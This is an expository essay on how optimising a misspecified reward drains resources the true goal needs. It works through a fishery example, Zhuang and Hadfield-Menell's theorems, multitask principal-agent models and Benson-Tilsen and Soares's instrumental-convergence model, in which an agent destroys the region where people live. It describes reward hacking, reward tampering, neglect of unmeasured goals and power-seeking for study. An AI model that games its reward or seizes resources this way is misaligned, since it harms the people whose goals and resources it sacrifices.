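# How Optimising a Misspecified Reward Can Exhaust a Resource the True Goal Needs

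## What the problem is and the terms needed to state it

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as they can. Designers can rarely put everything they want into the reward, so they use a proxy, a simpler quantity that stands in for the goal. An agent that maximises the proxy can do badly at the goal, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines specification gaming as undesired action that nevertheless scores highly on the evaluation function. In one form of this failure, the agent uses up a limited resource that the goal depends on, because it can turn that resource into proxy reward.

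The owners of a fishery might hire a manager, human or software, to set the catch each year, and score the manager on tonnes landed. The owners also need the fish stock to survive, but the score doesn't measure this, so the manager may get the highest score by catching all the fish. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) describes a similar task in a simulated fishery, where a learning agent observes the number of fish, sets a quota and receives the harvest as its reward.

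### Rewards, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $x$, a set of actions $a$, a starting state, transition probabilities $P(x' \mid x, a)$ for the next state given the present state and action, and a reward at each step. In the fishery, the state is the tonnage of fish at the start of the year, the action is the catch $h$, and the transition is the regrowth of the remaining fish. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action, such as "land 5 tonnes every year".

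Two reward functions matter here. The true reward $R$ scores outcomes as the designers value them. The proxy reward $\tilde{R}$ is the function the agent actually maximises. Some invented numbers will help. Suppose the sea holds 100 tonnes, a catch of 5 tonnes grows back within the year, and an empty sea stays empty. The owners value each tonne landed at 1, and they value each year that opens with fish in the sea at a further 10 (the fish attract divers, say). Then

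$$\tilde{R}(x,h) = h, \qquad R(x,h) = \begin{cases} h + 10 & \text{if } x > 0 \\ h & \text{if } x = 0. \end{cases}$$

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the manager has only two policies to choose from. The *clear* policy lands all 100 tonnes in the first year, and the *sustain* policy lands 5 tonnes a year forever.

Comparing them requires adding up rewards over time. The discounted return multiplies each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it as

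$$J_R(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(x_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the expected value when the agent follows $\pi$. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ turns the sum into a per-step figure, so a steady 5 tonnes a year has a return of 5. Some authors leave the factor out, which changes no ranking. With $\gamma = 0.9$, *clear* has a proxy return of $0.1 \times 100 = 10$ and *sustain* has 5, so the manager clears the sea.

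The main alternative is the average reward, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use:

$$\bar{R}(\pi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(x_0, a_0) + R(x_1, a_1) + \dots + R(x_{n-1}, a_{n-1})\big]}{n}.$$

One enormous catch adds nothing to an average over infinite time, so *clear* now has a proxy score of 0 and *sustain* has a score of 5. Optimising the proxy therefore selects *sustain*, and the fish survive. Only the treatment of time differs between the two calculations. When the reward depends on the state alone, the average can also be calculated from the state-visit distribution, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state. The average is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its share. Under *clear*, the empty sea has a share of one.

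The true-reward loss measures what the proxy costs. It is the true reward of the best policy for the true reward, minus the true reward of the policy that is best for the proxy:

$$L = J_R(\pi^*_R) - J_R(\pi^*_{\tilde{R}}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, *sustain* has a true return of $5 + 10 = 15$. *Clear* has a true return of $0.1 \times (100 + 10) = 11$, which includes the 10 because its first year starts with fish in the sea. The manager has maximised the score, but the owners lose 4 a year in discounted terms.

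### The three ingredients

This failure requires a limited resource, a true reward that depends on it, and an action that converts it into proxy reward. An essential resource is something limited without which the true reward falls sharply, such as a fish stock, a reserve of money or a user's attention. Conversion is any action that uses up some of a resource and yields proxy reward in return. Depletion is any reduction in the resource, and exhaustion is its reduction to the lowest possible level. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, opens with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His story meets all three conditions because he needed food, had a limited supply of it, and turned it into gold by touching it.

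Taking the ingredients away one at a time, with $\gamma = 0.9$ throughout, shows that the fishery's trouble depends on each of them.

| Version of the fishery | Proxy return, *clear* / *sustain* | True return, *clear* / *sustain* | Manager's choice | True-reward loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 / 5 | 11 / 15 | *clear* | 4 |
| Sea refills to 100 tonnes each year, whatever the catch | 100 / 5 | 110 / 15 | *clear*, every year | 0 |
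| Owners receive their extra 10 with or without fish | 10 / 5 | 20 / 15 | *clear* | 0 |
| Score counts at most 5 tonnes a year | 0.5 / 5 | 11 / 15 | *sustain* | 0 |

In the second row, the resource is no longer limited. In the third row, the true reward no longer depends on the resource, and the owners would empty the sea themselves. In the last row, the manager can still empty the sea, but the extra fish earn nothing.

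Even without conversion, a proxy that leaves something out can do harm, though the harm is milder. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe a household robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. The robot may leave the other two rooms dirty, but it has no reason to make them dirtier, because that wouldn't make the attic cleaner. An agent that can convert a resource does have a reason to take it away from the true goal.

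This failure requires all three ingredients, but they do not guarantee it. If $\gamma$ rises to 0.99 in the original fishery, *clear* has a proxy return of 1 and *sustain* has 5, so a manager scored on catch alone keeps the fish. In this fishery, the manager's best choice switches from *clear* to *sustain* at $\gamma = 0.95$.

### Where proxies come from

In chess, a designer can write down the true reward exactly. Van Roy gives it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Few goals can be specified this exactly, so designers use proxies, which they obtain in several ways.

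Designers write some reward functions by hand. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a designer who does this usually has a typical range of behaviour in mind and picks a reward that tracks the goal within that range. Their example is a traffic simulator that uses average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes. Among ordinary human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Similarly, catch is a reasonable proxy for the health of a fishery as long as people fish in the customary way.

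Other proxies are learned. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers train language models, where the usual proxy is a reward model: a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Rewards learned from human choices have their own weakness, since people often choose a thing for what it leads to. Developers sometimes replace the human judges with another AI system, whose blind spots pass into the reward. For mathematics and programming, they use automatic tests, such as answer checkers and unit tests. These look more objective, but Wang and colleagues point out that a test of the final answer does not check how the model reached it.

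All of these proxies are open to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning this usually means that optimising the proxy improves the true reward for a while and then lowers it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this pattern in small artificial environments with randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards. They found a drop in 19.3% of their experiments, so the law describes a tendency. The figure is not an estimate for real systems, because designers do not choose their proxies at random. It also misses some losses of true reward, since a proxy that raises the true reward steadily but leaves it well short of the best possible value shows no drop.

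A definition of "proxy" has to rule out functions that never resembled the goal. Maximising the negative of the true reward is a disaster, but nobody would call it a hacked proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions visited by some base policy, meaning whatever behaviour the designers start from. The correlation may fail elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues set a much stricter condition for a safe proxy. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the functions rank some two policies in opposite orders, as catch and the owners' true reward do with *clear* and *sustain*. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, every pair is hackable unless the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies the same. Nearly every proxy anyone would use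 fails that test, so hackability is too broad to identify the cases where an agent ruins something essential.

### Tampering and incompetence

An agent can also score well by interfering with the scoring. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) further divides tampering into influencing the reward function itself and influencing the information that reaches it. A manager could do the first by rewriting the bonus formula and the second by pressing down on the weighing scale. The manager who clears the sea does neither, because the fish are real, the weights are correct, and the formula is the one the owners wrote, so more secure scales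 would not have helped. Skalse and colleagues object that the line between gaming and tampering is somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects. That seems right, but the distinction is still useful here because exhaustion requires no interference with the scoring and the remedies for gaming and tampering differ enough.

A manager scored on the owners' true reward could still empty the sea through incompetence, for example by overestimating how fast fish breed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* calls the general problem the reward-result gap, where the reward is right but the agent still fails, perhaps because it explored too little or because training stalled. A better optimiser helps with incompetence but can make matters worse when the reward is a bad proxy. Under the bad proxy, the fishery's owners would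 have been better off with a manager who couldn't find all the fish.

Myopia and a misspecified reward are easy to confuse in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares several learning methods on a simulated fishery and includes a myopic agent, which drives the stock to zero within roughly fifteen steps. This agent ignores later steps, so the collapse is poor evidence that the reward lacks a term.

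### Mistaken and justified depletion

Sometimes the designers would accept a mediocre outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring only when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that of the base policy. A policy can therefore lose true reward relative to the best alternative without counting as reward hacking. If the fishery had previously been run so badly that its true return was 9, *clear* would be an improvement at 11 and so would not be hacking by their definition. Its loss against *sustain* would still be 4.

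Using up a resource can be the best thing to do. Suppose the owners value a living stock at 2 a year instead of 10. *Clear* then has a true return of 10.2 and *sustain* has 7, so an owner in full control would empty the sea. Depletion is a mistake if and only if another available policy has a higher true return, so depletion alone does not prove that the reward was misspecified. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes the same concession in a more general model. The paper calls a feature of the world an unmentioned attribute if the true utility depends on it but the proxy leaves it out. In the model, if optimisation of the proxy settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there, but the paper notes that this "may not even be suboptimal".

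In economic models, whether a sole owner should fish a stock to extinction depends largely on how the discount rate compares with the growth rate of a very small stock (a discount rate of about 11% a year corresponds to $\gamma = 0.9$). Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2016), in *Harvesting the Commons*, state that depletion is optimal for a group that acts together if a vanishingly small stock grows at a rate below the members' discount rate. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, find that when the benefits of fishing are a nonlinear function of the harvest, a high interest rate justifies extinction only if the initial stock is small. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, adds a case in which extinction can be optimal even at a low discount rate. If a species cannot sustain itself below some minimum population,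 and the stock starts just above that minimum, rebuilding takes so long that fishing it out is more profitable, provided the last fish are worth catching.

These results are sensitive to their assumptions. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, showed that a well-known argument that extinction can be socially optimal for slow-growing species depends on special assumptions about harvest technology. Under a more standard assumption, even a species with very low growth potential should survive. Cropper's model assumes that the marginal benefit of the harvest is finite, which, as Cropper notes, means that the resource is not essential for survival. The proof that extinction can be the right choice therefore does not extend to a stock that its owners cannot live without.

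## How a proxy draws resources away from goals it leaves out

The fishery manager does the damage over time, but this kind of failure can also occur without regrowth or discounting, when an agent divides a fixed budget among several goals and the proxy counts only some of them. The budget might be money, floor space or a user's attention. Whatever the agent uses for a goal the proxy counts is no longer available for the others.

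### A fixed budget and a partial proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by $L$ attributes, each of which the designers would like to be higher. A state is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_L)$, and the true utility $U(x)$ rises strictly with every one of them. (In this section $L$ counts attributes and no longer stands for the true-reward loss.) Two limits apply:

$$C(x) \le 0, \qquad x_i \ge b_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

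The budget constraint $C$ is a continuous function that strictly increases in every attribute, so raising any attribute uses more of the budget. The lowest level attribute $i$ can reach is $b_i$.

The designers give the agent a proxy utility $\tilde{U}$ that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$, and rises strictly with each of them. The others are the unmentioned attributes. The agent starts in some state and moves continuously through feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that its search is thorough, meaning that its proxy utility eventually comes as close as possible to the highest feasible value, or grows without limit if no highest value exists.

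The paper's Theorem 1 is the earlier result that every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound if the agent's path settles at a final state $x^*$. The proof is an exchange argument that begins by supposing some unmentioned attribute $k$ ended above its lower bound.

1. Lower $x^*_k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Because $C$ is strictly increasing, this frees some of the budget.
2. Raise a mentioned attribute $j$ by a small amount $\delta$. Because $C$ is continuous, a small enough $\delta$ costs no more than step 1 freed, so the new state is feasible.
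3. Compare the proxy utilities. The fall in attribute $k$ leaves the proxy unchanged and the rise in attribute $j$ increases it, so the new state scores strictly higher than $x^*$.

A thorough agent cannot settle at a state when another feasible state scores strictly higher. Attribute $k$ must therefore end at $b_k$.

Steps 1 and 2 carry out the conversion. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that $C$ increases in every attribute, which makes every unmentioned attribute convertible into every mentioned one. Real goals do not always compete like this, and the conversion fails over any range where an unmentioned attribute supports a mentioned one. For example, a video platform that makes its users miserable may lose viewing time, in which case a cut in well-being frees nothing that the platform could turn into revenue.

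Depleting an attribute can also be the right choice, as it was for owners who put little value on living fish. Suppose two attributes $p$ and $q$ share a budget $p + q \le 10$, neither can fall below 0, and the true utility is $10p + q$. An agent that maximises the proxy $p$ chooses $p = 10$ and $q = 0$. This gives a true utility of 100, the highest available, so the true-reward loss is zero.

### A loss with a limit

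Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The four attributes are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is their sum. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers choose ad revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy. The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high.

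The following numbers are added for illustration. Every lower bound is 0, and the system starts at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, with the attributes in the order above.

| State | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the true utility: (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| Late in the optimisation: (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| Best for the proxy: (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

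If the agent raises the two mentioned attributes equally and lowers the other two equally, it passes through these states from top to bottom. True utility rises at first, because the starting state has too little revenue and engagement even by the designers' own standard. After $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ it falls. The final step, from 14 to 14.14 on the proxy, lowers true utility by 1.86, and only this step leaves the designers worse off than at the start. The damage comes late because the constraint squares each attribute. At $(7, 7, 1, 1)$, a small increase in revenue lowers diversity by about seven times as much.

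The final true utility is 5.86 below the best available. Including more attributes in the proxy would shrink this loss. An agent rewarded for the sum of $m$ of the four attributes ends with a true utility of $10\sqrt{m}$, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.14 for two, 17.32 for three and 20 for all four. With three attributes in the proxy, the fourth still ends at zero, as Theorem 1 requires, but true utility rises above its starting value of 16.

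As written, this example is not a case of Theorem 2, under which the loss has no limit, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as one. Its $C$ is a sum of squares, which is not increasing below zero. Lowering diversity from 0 to −3 raises its square from 0 to 9, which uses up budget instead of freeing it. Even if diversity and well-being could fall to −100, the agent would leave them at 0, and true utility would stay at 14.14. With lower bounds of 0, this problem does not arise for Theorem 1, because $C$ increases over the values the attributes can take.

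### A loss without a limit

Theorem 2 identifies the problems in which an incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. For any level $u$ of true utility, the acceptable set is all the states that satisfy the budget constraint and have a true utility of at least $u$, ignoring the lower bounds for now. The theorem concerns whether these sets are compact, which here means that they include their edges and do not extend to infinity in any direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain compactness as meaning that a large enough change to the world, in any direction, leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable.

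The theorem states that the acceptable sets are compact for every $u$ if and only if the following condition holds. For every $u$, every incomplete proxy of the kind described above and every unmentioned attribute $k$, there is a threshold such that, if $b_k$ is below it, thorough optimisation of the proxy reduces true utility to $u$ or lower. Since $u$ can be any number, the loss can be arbitrarily large if the unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

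The proof that compactness leads to this result reuses the exchange argument. On a compact set the proxy has a maximum, so some acceptable state scores at least as high as all the others. If $b_k$ is low enough, the unmentioned attribute $k$ can be lowered slightly from that state and a mentioned one raised. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than any acceptable state, so an agent that pushes its score towards the highest feasible value must leave the acceptable set. For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that an acceptable set is not compact, so that some attribute can grow or shrink without limit while true utility stays at $u$ or above. They then construct a proxy that an agent can optimise fully along a path that keeps returning to acceptable states.

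A second budget shows how lopsided the exchange can become. Let there be two attributes with

$$e^a + e^d \le 2, \qquad U = a + d, \qquad d \ge -10,$$

and let the proxy be $a$ alone. The agent starts at $a = d = 0$, where true utility is 0. No feasible state does better, because the average of $e^a$ and $e^d$ is at least $e^{(a+d)/2}$, and the constraint keeps that average at or below 1.

| $d$ | Highest feasible $a$ (proxy utility) | True utility |
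|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.490 | −0.510 |
| −3 | 0.668 | −2.332 |
| −10 | 0.693 | −9.307 |

By $d = -3$, the agent has 96% of the proxy utility it can ever obtain. Lowering $d$ by the remaining seven units adds only 0.025 to proxy utility, but a thorough agent does it anyway. If $d$ could fall to −100, true utility would end near −99.3, while proxy utility could never rise above 0.693.

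This budget is equivalent to an ordinary one without exponentials. If $z = e^a$ and $y = e^d$ are the amounts of two goods, the constraint becomes $z + y \le 2$, and the true utility becomes $\ln z + \ln y$, which falls without limit as either good runs out. The floor of −10 on $d$ keeps $y$ above about 0.000045. The agent is therefore dividing two units between two goods that the designers cannot do without, but the proxy counts only one of them. The unlimited loss in this example comes from $y$ being absolutely essential, whereas in the recommendation example the designers lose only one unit of utility for each unit of diversity lost, right down to zero.

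To help find such cases, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial x_i}{\partial C / \partial x_i},$$

the true utility gained per unit of budget spent on attribute $i$. Their Proposition 1 gives conditions that together guarantee compact acceptable sets. The sensitivity of each attribute must never increase as the attribute rises, and it must tend to zero. $U$ and $C$ must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Finally, the slope of $C$ in each attribute must stay above some fixed positive number.

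As the agent moves resources from attribute $k$ to attribute $j$, each unit added to $j$ raises true utility by less than the one before, and eventually by almost nothing. Each unit taken from $k$ lowers true utility by at least as much as the one before. However much the first transfers help, later ones reduce true utility, and the loss keeps growing. This never happens in the earlier example with true utility $10p + q$, because the sensitivities stay at 10 and 1. Even if $q$ could fall to −1,000, the designers would want it to, since $p$ could then rise to 1,010 for a true utility of 9,100.

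The conditions in Proposition 1 are sufficient but not necessary for the acceptable sets to be compact. In the exponential example, the slope of $C$ in $d$ is $e^d$, which shrinks towards zero as $d$ falls, so the condition on slopes fails. The acceptable sets are still compact, because the constraint keeps both attributes below 0.693, and a true utility of at least $u$ then keeps both above $u - 0.693$.

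Both theorems also require the proxy to omit an attribute completely, and the results change a good deal if it does not. With the proxy $a + 0.1d$, the agent in the exponential example stops at $d \approx -1.7$ with a true utility of about −1.1, however low the floor. An attribute with a tenth of its proper weight still suffers, but the agent no longer runs it down to its minimum. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under further assumptions, holding the unmentioned attributes fixed or revising the proxy along the way prevents the loss.)

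### Effort moves to the measured task

Economists analysed a version of this problem for human workers decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would give up encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills in the test.

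In the central version of the model, the scarce resource is the worker's attention. The worker chooses how many hours $t_1$ and $t_2$ to spend on two tasks, at a personal cost $c(t_1 + t_2)$ that depends only on the total. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so they will work some hours without a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, which depends on $t_2$, but not courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail, which depend on $t_1$. Without any $t_1$ the job is worthless. They prove that among contracts that pay a base wage plus a multiple of measured performance, the best is a flat wage, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. Any bonus makes an hour on the measured task pay more than an hour on the other, while both are equally tiring, so the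 builder spends no time on the unmeasured task. With a flat wage, the builder doesn't care how the hours are divided and is willing to divide them as the homeowner asks.

Suppose the builder willingly works 40 hours a week, spending $t_1$ hours on one task and $t_2$ on the other, and the week's work is worth $\sqrt{t_1 t_2}$ to the homeowner. If the builder earns a flat wage and splits the time evenly, the work is worth 20. With a bonus of one cent an hour for the measured task, the builder spends all 40 hours on it, and the work is worth nothing because the other task gets no time. It would still be worth nothing if a larger bonus persuaded the builder to work 60 hours.

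The same exchange argument applies here, with hours as the budget and zero hours as the lower bound. The solution is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because a constant reward gives an agent no reason to prefer one action over another, whereas a builder on a flat wage still has a reason to follow instructions.

Few jobs are as extreme as the builder's. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat tasks that compete only partly, with a general cost function $c(t_1, t_2)$. If the employer can measure the first task without error and cannot measure the second at all, and the worker does some of both, their formula for the best bonus on the first task reduces to

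$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2 \, \frac{c_{12}}{c_{22}}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, and the subscripts on $c$ denote second derivatives of the cost. The ratio $c_{12}/c_{22}$ is the effort that the worker withdraws from the second task for each extra unit on the first. The bonus should equal the value of the measured task minus the value of whatever it displaces. If the tasks do not compete, the ratio is zero and the employer can pay full value for the measured task without harming the other. If work on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and a proxy that leaves out the second task helps it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constraint excludes both harmless cases, because every attribute in their model competes with every other.

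Holmstrom and Milgrom come closer to describing a resource being used up, rather than a task being ignored, when they discuss equipment. They note that factory workers on piece rates may abuse shared machines or take poor care of them. In their model, a worker divides attention between producing output and looking after an asset whose change in value nobody can measure. If the firm owns the asset and needs both activities, a flat wage is again the best contract, because any bonus for output would lead the worker to stop looking after the asset. If the worker owns the asset, the worker bears the loss from wear and tear, so the asset enters the worker's objective even though the performance measure still omits it. Whenever worker ownership is better than firm ownership, the best contract includes a bonus for output.

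As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms, some of which sold through their own employees and some through independent representatives. The best predictor that a firm used its own employees was difficulty in measuring what each salesperson sold. This fits the model's prediction about which contracts firms choose, but it is only indirect evidence that effort moves toward what is measured.

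*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes a more vivid case. The American bank Wells Fargo gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell additional products to existing customers. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The fake accounts earned the bank about \$2.6 million. It paid \$185 million in penalties, and Holmström considers the damage to its reputation by far the greatest harm. In effect, the managers used up the bank's reputation to raise measured sales. Holmström himself classes the fake accounts as manipulation, meaning activity that raises the measure without producing anything of value. Both descriptions fit, because opening the accounts inflated the proxy and also damaged the bank's reputation. This is a single scandal, chosen because it fits the argument, so it cannot establish how often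 strong incentives lead to this result.

### The multitask model applied to AI agents

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems. An agent's work has $N$ dimensions of quality, such as accuracy, brevity and tone, but the evaluation covers only $K < N$ of them. The agent divides a finite amount of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. The designers give dimension $i$ a weight $w_i$, and the evaluation gives each dimension it covers a reward weight $r_i$.

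Wang and Huang do not assume that the agent cares only about the evaluation. They assume that it acts as if it gave each dimension the weight

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not,} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, which they call the alignment gap, lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent would share the designers' goal exactly, and at $\lambda = 1$ it would pursue only the score. For any value in between, they prove that each uncovered dimension receives at most as much effort as the designers would choose for it, and that true utility falls short of the best possible. The reason is that the agent undervalues the uncovered dimensions relative to the others, so some of the effort flows away from them.

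The loss in true utility depends on the parameters. Suppose there are ten units of effort and two dimensions, only one of which the evaluation covers. Let all the weights $w_i$ and $r_i$ be 1, let $\lambda$ be one half, and let effort $t$ produce quality $2\sqrt{t}$. The designers would put 5 units into each dimension. The agent puts 8 into the covered dimension and 2 into the other, which leaves true utility about 5% below its maximum. Full exhaustion, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1, corresponds to $\lambda = 1$.

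Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting where an agent will spend too much or too little effort. For each dimension, the index is the ratio $\tilde{w}_i / w_i$, which developers could estimate before release by examining the reward model. They claim that if every dimension has the same returns to effort, a covered dimension gets too much effort exactly when its index exceeds 1. The example contradicts this, because the covered dimension has an index of 1 and still receives 8 units instead of 5. The threshold has to account for the effort freed from the neglected dimensions, which lowers it to about 0.79 in this example.

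Wang and Huang consider agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Each new tool adds a dimension of quality (whether the agent uses it properly), and many pairs of tools add another (whether one tool's output is suitable input for the other). If every pair matters, 10 tools produce 55 dimensions and 100 tools produce 5,050. A developer who maintains five checks for each tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and about 10% with 100. They prove that the covered share tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

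They then conclude that the severity of reward hacking increases "structurally and without bound". This conclusion assumes that the distortion always grows as coverage shrinks. They do not prove this, and it is not always true. The table extends the example above to more dimensions, but the evaluation still covers only one.

| Number of dimensions | Share not covered | Effort on each uncovered dimension, as a share of the ideal | Loss of true utility |
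|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 0.5% |

With 100 dimensions, coverage and loss are both close to zero, because one slightly overvalued dimension can draw only a little effort from each of the other 99. If the evaluation weighted that dimension at 100 instead of 1, the loss would be about 80%. The loss therefore depends on how strongly the evaluation rewards what it measures as well as on how much it leaves out.

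Wang and Huang write that no alignment researcher should be able to deny their axioms. They may be right about the axioms, most of which amount to saying that quality has many sides and that evaluation and effort are finite. But the results depend at least as much on the formula for the agent's weights and on the assumption that effort on one dimension does not improve another. Wang and Huang concede that the distortion weakens if, for example, careful reasoning improves both an evaluated and an unevaluated dimension. They report no experiments but suggest giving the same model more tools and checking whether the unevaluated parts of its work get worse. They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start to degrade the evaluation itself, but state that they have not proved it.

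### Taking resources from a region the agent ignores

In the multitask models, an agent shifts its own effort between tasks, but an agent might also take resources that other people are using. Several writers on AI risk have argued that almost any ambitious goal would give a capable agent a reason to acquire resources, a claim known as instrumental convergence. The standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns as much matter as it can into paperclips. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this argument mathematically and gives an explicit condition under which the agent takes resources from a part of the world that its utility function ignores.

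The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions are possible there, and an action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources can move between regions, but regions don't otherwise affect each other. The agent's utility is a sum of one term per region, each depending on the final state of that region. The agent is indifferent to a region if its term is constant.

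Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if every step gives back at least the resources it used and some step yields more. They prove that every optimal strategy extracts resources from a region to which the agent is indifferent if three conditions hold:

- a cheap lunch exists in that region, and the agent can spare the resources to carry it out;
- the proceeds are enough to pay for some plan in the other regions;
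- that plan achieves more utility than the agent could get in the other regions without any additional resources.

The result extends to an agent that cares somewhat about the region. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most $\Delta$, the agent still extracts resources from the region when using them elsewhere raises its utility by more than $\Delta$.

A toy world made of bits illustrates the theorem. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to switch a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. The world has two regions of four bits each. The agent values the first, which starts as 0000, and is indifferent to the second, which starts as 1011 and is where people live. The agent can get a utility of 2 from the first region alone by burning two bits and switching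 the other two. It can get a utility of 4 by burning all four bits of the second region and using the energy to switch every bit of the first. Every optimal strategy therefore destroys the entire second region.

The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something from the ignored region, although in the example it takes everything. If the first region had been 0111, the agent would have needed only one unit of energy and could have left three of the ignored region's four bits alone. The agent exhausts the region only if it has a use for every unit. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that, in the bit world, the agent burns all the bits of the ignored region, or all but one, if the other regions begin with at least as many 0s as a single region has bits.

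Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that it is unsurprising that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat humanity badly. He points out that the weight on each region is an input to the model, presumably chosen by human designers, who could give the human region a large one. The objection is partly right, because the theorem doesn't show how likely designers are to leave something out. But a large weight is not enough by itself. In the bit world, an agent that places a high value on 1s in the human region sets as many of that region's bits to 1 as it can and burns the rest, so people who preferred 1011 still lose it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the related claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals contains some truth but may have limited predictive value.

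The assumption that utility is additive is a more technical weak point. Because utility is a sum over regions that interact only through resources, the agent can ruin one region without side effects in another. Real regions also depend on each other in other ways, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that independent regions are not entirely realistic. An agent whose factories needed the people next door to keep the roads open would have a reason to spare them, even if it didn't care about them. Thorstad suggests other forms of utility that would resist harmful trade-offs, including one with an upper bound. A bound can protect a region the agent values by keeping the possible gain elsewhere below $\Delta$. It does not protect a region to which the agent is indifferent unless the agent reaches the bound, because until then any improvement elsewhere, however small, is enough reason to ruin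 that region.

The model also represents other agents only as part of how a region responds to an action. Earlier writers had argued that powerful machines would cooperate with people because trade benefits both sides. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that the agent would trade only as long as trade yielded more than taking the resources by force. They allow that trade may well be the better option for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity. Similarly, if people defend a region, the agent must use more resources to take what is there, and if it must use too many, the plan no longer qualifies as a cheap lunch. The theorem is therefore most applicable where the agent is much more powerful than anyone who objects, or where nobody is watching the resource.

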